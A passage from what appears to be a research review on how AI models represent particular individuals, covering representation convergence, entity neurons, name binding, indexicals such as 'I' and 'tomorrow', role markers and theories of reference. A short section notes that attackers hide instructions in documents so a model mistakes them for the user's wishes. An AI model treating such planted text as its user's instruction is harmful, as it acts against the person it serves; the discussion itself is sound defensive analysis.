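These results mainly concern kinds of things. A network can do well by placing a photograph of a kitchen near photographs of other kitchens, without having to recognise when two photographs show the same kitchen. The Wikipedia score is an average over all items, whether they show a general type of thing or a particular one.

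The test also becomes stricter as the number of items grows. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, explain that in a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car. In a large one, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When they increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the share of the ten nearest neighbours that a vision model and a language model had in common fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Pairs of models that used the same type of data still shared 35–62%. Agreement between vision and language models stayed stable when the researchers compared the closest 1% of the collection instead of a fixed number of neighbours. They conclude that the two types of model share broad categories, as overlapping internet data would lead us to expect, but organise the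 details differently.

Language models agree with one another much more closely. Six of them, given detailed captions of photographs, ranked the similarities within each category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94–0.98. This comparison is the closest these experiments come to testing how models represent individuals, because the models must agree on how one dog differs from another of the same breed. But it doesn't test whether they represent two photographs as showing the same dog.

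Researchers disagree about how much convergence remains after correcting for measurement errors. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly because of their size. After a correction, agreement on overall layout largely disappeared, while agreement on near neighbours survived. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that this compared overall distances with local relationships, which changed both the scale and the type of measure. For each model, they joined all the items by the shortest possible network of links, then compared the links across models. Agreement on the links also survived the correction, but it was much weaker when the lengths of the links had to match too. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the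 correction itself can make overall agreement disappear, and that keeping the number of neighbours fixed explains at least part of the fall Koepke and colleagues found. It describes global convergence as an open question.

The disagreement about distances matters less for natural latents than it may seem, because isomorphism doesn't preserve distances. Distances could differ between models that still translate perfectly into each other. But sharing neighbours doesn't establish mediation or redundancy. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that without a criterion for what a representation is about, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a shared representation.

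Theory gives some support for convergence between models whose predictions differ slightly. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* proves that if two world models store their states as vectors, are as small as possible and behave almost alike, both map approximately onto a common model. The error grows in proportion to the difference in behaviour. The result can fail for ordinary hidden-state models. It also concerns whole world models, so it doesn't show that either model has a separate variable for Mia.

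### Names in novels

Work on individual people began with much simpler models that represent a word by the words around it. Herbelot (2015), in *Mr Darcy and Mr Toad, gentlemen*, built such representations for characters in *Pride and Prejudice* and *The Wind in the Willows*. The words associated with one person fitted together slightly less well than those associated with a kind. On a measure of average similarity, Darcy scored 0.22, "man" 0.24 and "gentleman" 0.25. Herbelot had expected the opposite, because Mr Darcy is only rich, while some men are rich and others poor.

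The method also often put characters in the wrong category. It correctly matched Darcy with "gentleman", but its best match for Mr Collins was "daughter", and for Mr Denny it was "news". Sparse data is part of the problem, since Denny appears only 11 times in the novel and Darcy 416 times. Herbelot proposed starting with the representation of a kind, such as "man", and adjusting it to fit the contexts in which the name appears. She reports that this works better. Her approach treats an individual as a kind plus that individual's distinguishing features, much as Mia's data can be divided into what all children share and what is specific to her.

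In *Novel Aficionados and Doppelgängers*, Bruera and Herbelot (2021) tested whether characters could be matched across the two halves of a novel. They used 59 novels and built one representation of every character from each half. Given a character's representation from one half, a model ranked all the characters in the other half by similarity, and a perfect score meant ranking the same character first. For comparison, they ran the same test on an equal number of common nouns from each novel.

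All six models did better on common nouns than on names. The most common score for nouns was perfect, while names had a much longer tail of poor scores, and performance on names fell as the number of characters rose. In a harder version of the task, the models had to match characters in a novel with those in its Wikipedia page. The more advanced models were again worse at names, but the simplest one, which counted neighbouring words, was better at them.

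The matching task resembles a redundancy check, because it tests whether either half of a novel is enough to identify a character. But software had already determined which mentions belonged to the same person by replacing "Mr. Darcy" and "Darcy" with a single label throughout, just as the user's boundary determines which molecules belong to the flower. The six models also predate today's large language models, so the results don't show how well a current model would do.

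### Neurons for famous names

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched larger models for single neurons that respond to one named thing. They gave the models phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and looked for the neuron most strongly and consistently active across them. They did this for 200 well-known names, including 48 people and 82 places.

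In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six of 28 layers. Reversing and amplifying the one for Barack Obama cut a score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a similar test, including 26 of the 48 for people and 56 of the 82 for places, though the difference between people and places could be chance.

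The researchers then replaced the name in a question with "X" and activated the neuron artificially. They tested 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name. The correct answer was among the model's five most likely next words 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they activated a neuron for something else. They chose the activation strength separately for each name, so 63% may be an overestimate. The effects were weaker in the other models they tested.

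Misspellings of "Barack Obama" mostly led to the same neuron, as did versions of "Paris" in other languages. This suggests that the neurons respond to more than spelling. However, some names for different things share a neuron, including "Japan" and "Empire of Japan", "Madrid" and the football club "Atlético de Madrid", and "Troy" and "Helen of Troy". The researchers measured activity at the end of each name, which may explain why names with the same last word share a neuron. "David", "Peter" and "Paul" are also each listed with a single neuron, although many people have those names.

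These neurons are good evidence that a model can have a usable internal representation of a famous individual. But the experiments don't test whether one model's representation of Obama corresponds to another model's, or to a person's concept of him.

### Keeping several people apart

Mia isn't famous, so a model has no ready-made neuron for her. When Ana describes the village in a message, the model has to connect each fact with the right person as it reads. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how nine models do this.

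One example uses two short texts. In the first, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the model's internal activity at the end of the second text into the same place in the first. The model's answer to the first question then depends on what kind of information they copied.

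| What the model uses to find the answer | New answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the list | Jam | Ann came second in the second text, and the second person in the first text loves jam |
| The name | Ale | The first text says that Ann loves ale |
| A direct pointer to the answer | Pie | Pie was the answer to the second question |

The models used all three methods. In a list of 20 people, position controlled the answer for those at the beginning or end. For those in the middle, position explained only about 20% of one model's behaviour, and that model relied more on the name and the direct pointer. A formula that combined the three methods predicted the models' answers with 95% agreement.

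Every name in these lists was different. If Ana's message mentioned two girls called Mia, looking up the name would find both, and position would be unreliable if they were in the middle of a long list. We might therefore expect a model to mix up the facts about them, but this experiment doesn't test that.

*Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) examines a different error with names, in which models can mistake a person for another kind of thing. It combines ambiguous two-sentence texts with real human names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, an organisation, a syndrome, a bacterium or a mineral, which gives about 60,000 test cases. A model that never made this error could still confuse the two Mias and give one's medicine to the other.

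### Working out who "I" is

Words like "I" can be used to test whether a model interprets them from the right person's perspective. Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz (2025), in *Un-considering Contextual Information*, used GPT-4o to help write 1,600 multiple-choice questions about "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow". If a teacher writes *Peter says that I am smart*, "I" refers to the teacher, but in *Peter says, "I am smart"*, it refers to Peter. Some questions included misleading background, such as a remark that Peter is arrogant, which suggests that he is praising himself in both sentences.

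The researchers tested four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

| Word | Accuracy outside quotation marks | Accuracy inside quotation marks |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 99% on average | Above 94% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 89% for Claude, and as low as 17% for DeepSeek with misleading background |
| "Here" | Above 96% or below 2%, depending on the background | From about 37% to above 97%, depending on the model |
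| "Tomorrow" | 100% for Claude and Gemini | 0% for Claude and Gemini |

Claude and Gemini always took "tomorrow" to mean the day after the narrator was writing, which is right outside quotation marks but wrong inside them, so it is necessary to test both kinds of sentence. Suppose Ana tells the system on Tuesday that the doctor said on Monday, "Start the medicine tomorrow." A system that made the same mistake would start it on Wednesday, a day late. "You" was also harder than "I", and the models' answers again depended too much on the background. Newer models may do better, but these results show that success with "I" doesn't carry over to other indexicals.

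"This" and "that" depend on where the speaker is. Watanabe, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models*, showed four open models pictures of a disc on a table 0.25, 1.5 or 2.75 metres away. They asked the models to describe the shape on the disc with a phrase such as "this red circle". People use "that" more often as the distance grows, but the models' choices didn't shift in the same way. In Japanese and Korean, the models gave the word for distant objects a probability below 5%, with one exception. The evidence is limited because each model correctly identified the colour and shape in only 12 to 50 of the 60 pictures, depending on the language.

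People aren't a uniform standard for judging models either. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) reports that, in its experiments with people, English speakers were reliable from their own perspective but inconsistent when they had to take the other person's. Chinese speakers switched between the two perspectives more fluently. A model that matched one group could therefore misread the other.

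### Which messages a model treats as its own

A chat model also has to distinguish its own "I" from Ana's. It receives the conversation as one text, with markers showing whether each message comes from the user, the assistant (the model's own role) or the system instructions. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same message in each of these roles and compared what happened inside 25 open models.

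In 13 of the models, internal activity distinguished the assistant's version from the other two. Seven of these 13 also identified the message as their own when asked who wrote it. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with probability 0.77 for messages in its own role and at most 0.07 for the others. No model that lacked the internal difference identified its messages as its own. If the two were unrelated, this pattern would arise by chance with probability 0.004. Recognition was almost unrelated to scores on a test of graduate-level science.

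The researchers edited this internal mark. When they gave the assistant's message the mark of a user's message, the probability of "you" fell to 0.07 or less in all six models they edited. The opposite edit made the models attribute a user's message to themselves, though the size of the effect varied widely. The researchers also tested the edits in a guessing game in which the writer of a message announced having chosen a secret number. Depending on the mark, a model acted as the chooser or the guesser, although nobody asked who wrote the message.

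This is a working version of the record the system needed when Ana's glasses sent it data. Markers in the conversation show whose message is whose, and some models carry that information into their later processing. These models can recognise a message as their own without having written it, because recognition depends on the role the conversation assigns. "Mine" refers to different messages for each model, so the models share a role but not a referent.

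The mark matters for Ana's safety as well as the model's self-knowledge. If a document in the conversation contains "I want the door left open", a model that confuses sources could treat this as Ana's wish. Attackers exploit this confusion by hiding instructions in documents. Li and colleagues note that their own edits can cause the same confusion on demand.

### Whether a model's names refer to anyone

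Some philosophers would say that even a model that passed all these tests would not refer to Mia by her name. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, identifies five positions in this debate:

- Models only manipulate symbols, and their words have no meaning.
- Their words have meaning through their relations to other words, but don't refer to things in the world.
- Their words refer because the structure of their representations resembles the structure of the world.
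- Their words refer because the models belong to chains of communication that lead back to the things named.
- Only chatbots can refer, because they have learned from human feedback.

Søgaard thinks supporters of the first two positions mostly agree. He rejects the last because feedback might leave a model unchanged, for instance if it was already performing perfectly. There would then be two identical models, only one of which could refer. His own view combines resemblance, which is a natural way to explain how a model's colour words refer, with chains, which suit proper names better.

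This division fits the problem of duplicates. If two girls are identical, resemblance alone can't make "Mia" refer to only one of them, but a chain can if the model takes the name from Ana.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that reference requires intentions. Suppose someone writes that Sita told David a joke and that he laughed. "He" is probably David, but the writer could mean another man, and the writer's intention settles which. If a model wrote the same words and had no intentions, there would be no fact about whom "he" meant. This also challenges the view based on chains, since Kripke's chains depend on speakers' intentions too.

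A defender can reply that a model inherits meaning without having intentions of its own. Søgaard quotes a version of this from Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who hold that a model's text has derivative meaning because it copies words from its training data in ways that are sensitive to whether the original text made sense. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) likewise describes models' reference as derivative, dependent on language and different from human reference. This reply depends on whether a name can keep its reference when it passes through something that has no intention to preserve it. A photocopy of Ana's note is still about Mia, which suggests that it can. But a photocopier doesn't compose new sentences, so the comparison doesn't settle whom "he" refers to when a model introduces the word itself.

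Ana can test whether the system brings medicine to the right girl without answering this question. Answering it would also tell her little about what is inside the model, because if chains are enough, a model could refer to Mia while having every fact about her wrong, like the cousin abroad.

### Testing the natural latent conditions

The experiments on pronouns, lists and messages test whether models can resolve references. The experiments on neighbours test whether representations of broad sets of items match across models. None of these experiments tests whether a model's variable for a particular person matches a human's, or measures both mediation and redundancy for such a variable.

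A direct test would take two texts about the same person as X₁ and X₂, and some pattern of activity in the model as Λ. It would measure how much uncertainty about Λ remains after the model reads either text alone, and how much the first text still helps to predict the second once Λ is known. The texts would have to leave out the person's name, because otherwise a variable that recorded only the name would automatically satisfy redundancy. The neurons that Yona and colleagues found might record only the name.

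Mediation could also be much easier to satisfy for Obama than for Mia. Suppose each text states whether the person is left-handed, and the texts have nothing else in common apart from whom they are about. If a model has learned that Obama is left-handed, the first text about him doesn't help it predict the second, so a variable that only identifies him mediates between them. The model has learned nothing about Mia from training. If one person in ten is left-handed, the first text supplies about 0.47 bits about the second, even given that both are about Mia. Her variable would therefore have to include her handedness as well as her identity to mediate between them.

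A test that used only famous people could therefore make models look better at representing individuals than they are. For Mia, the variable to examine is one the model builds as it reads Ana's messages.
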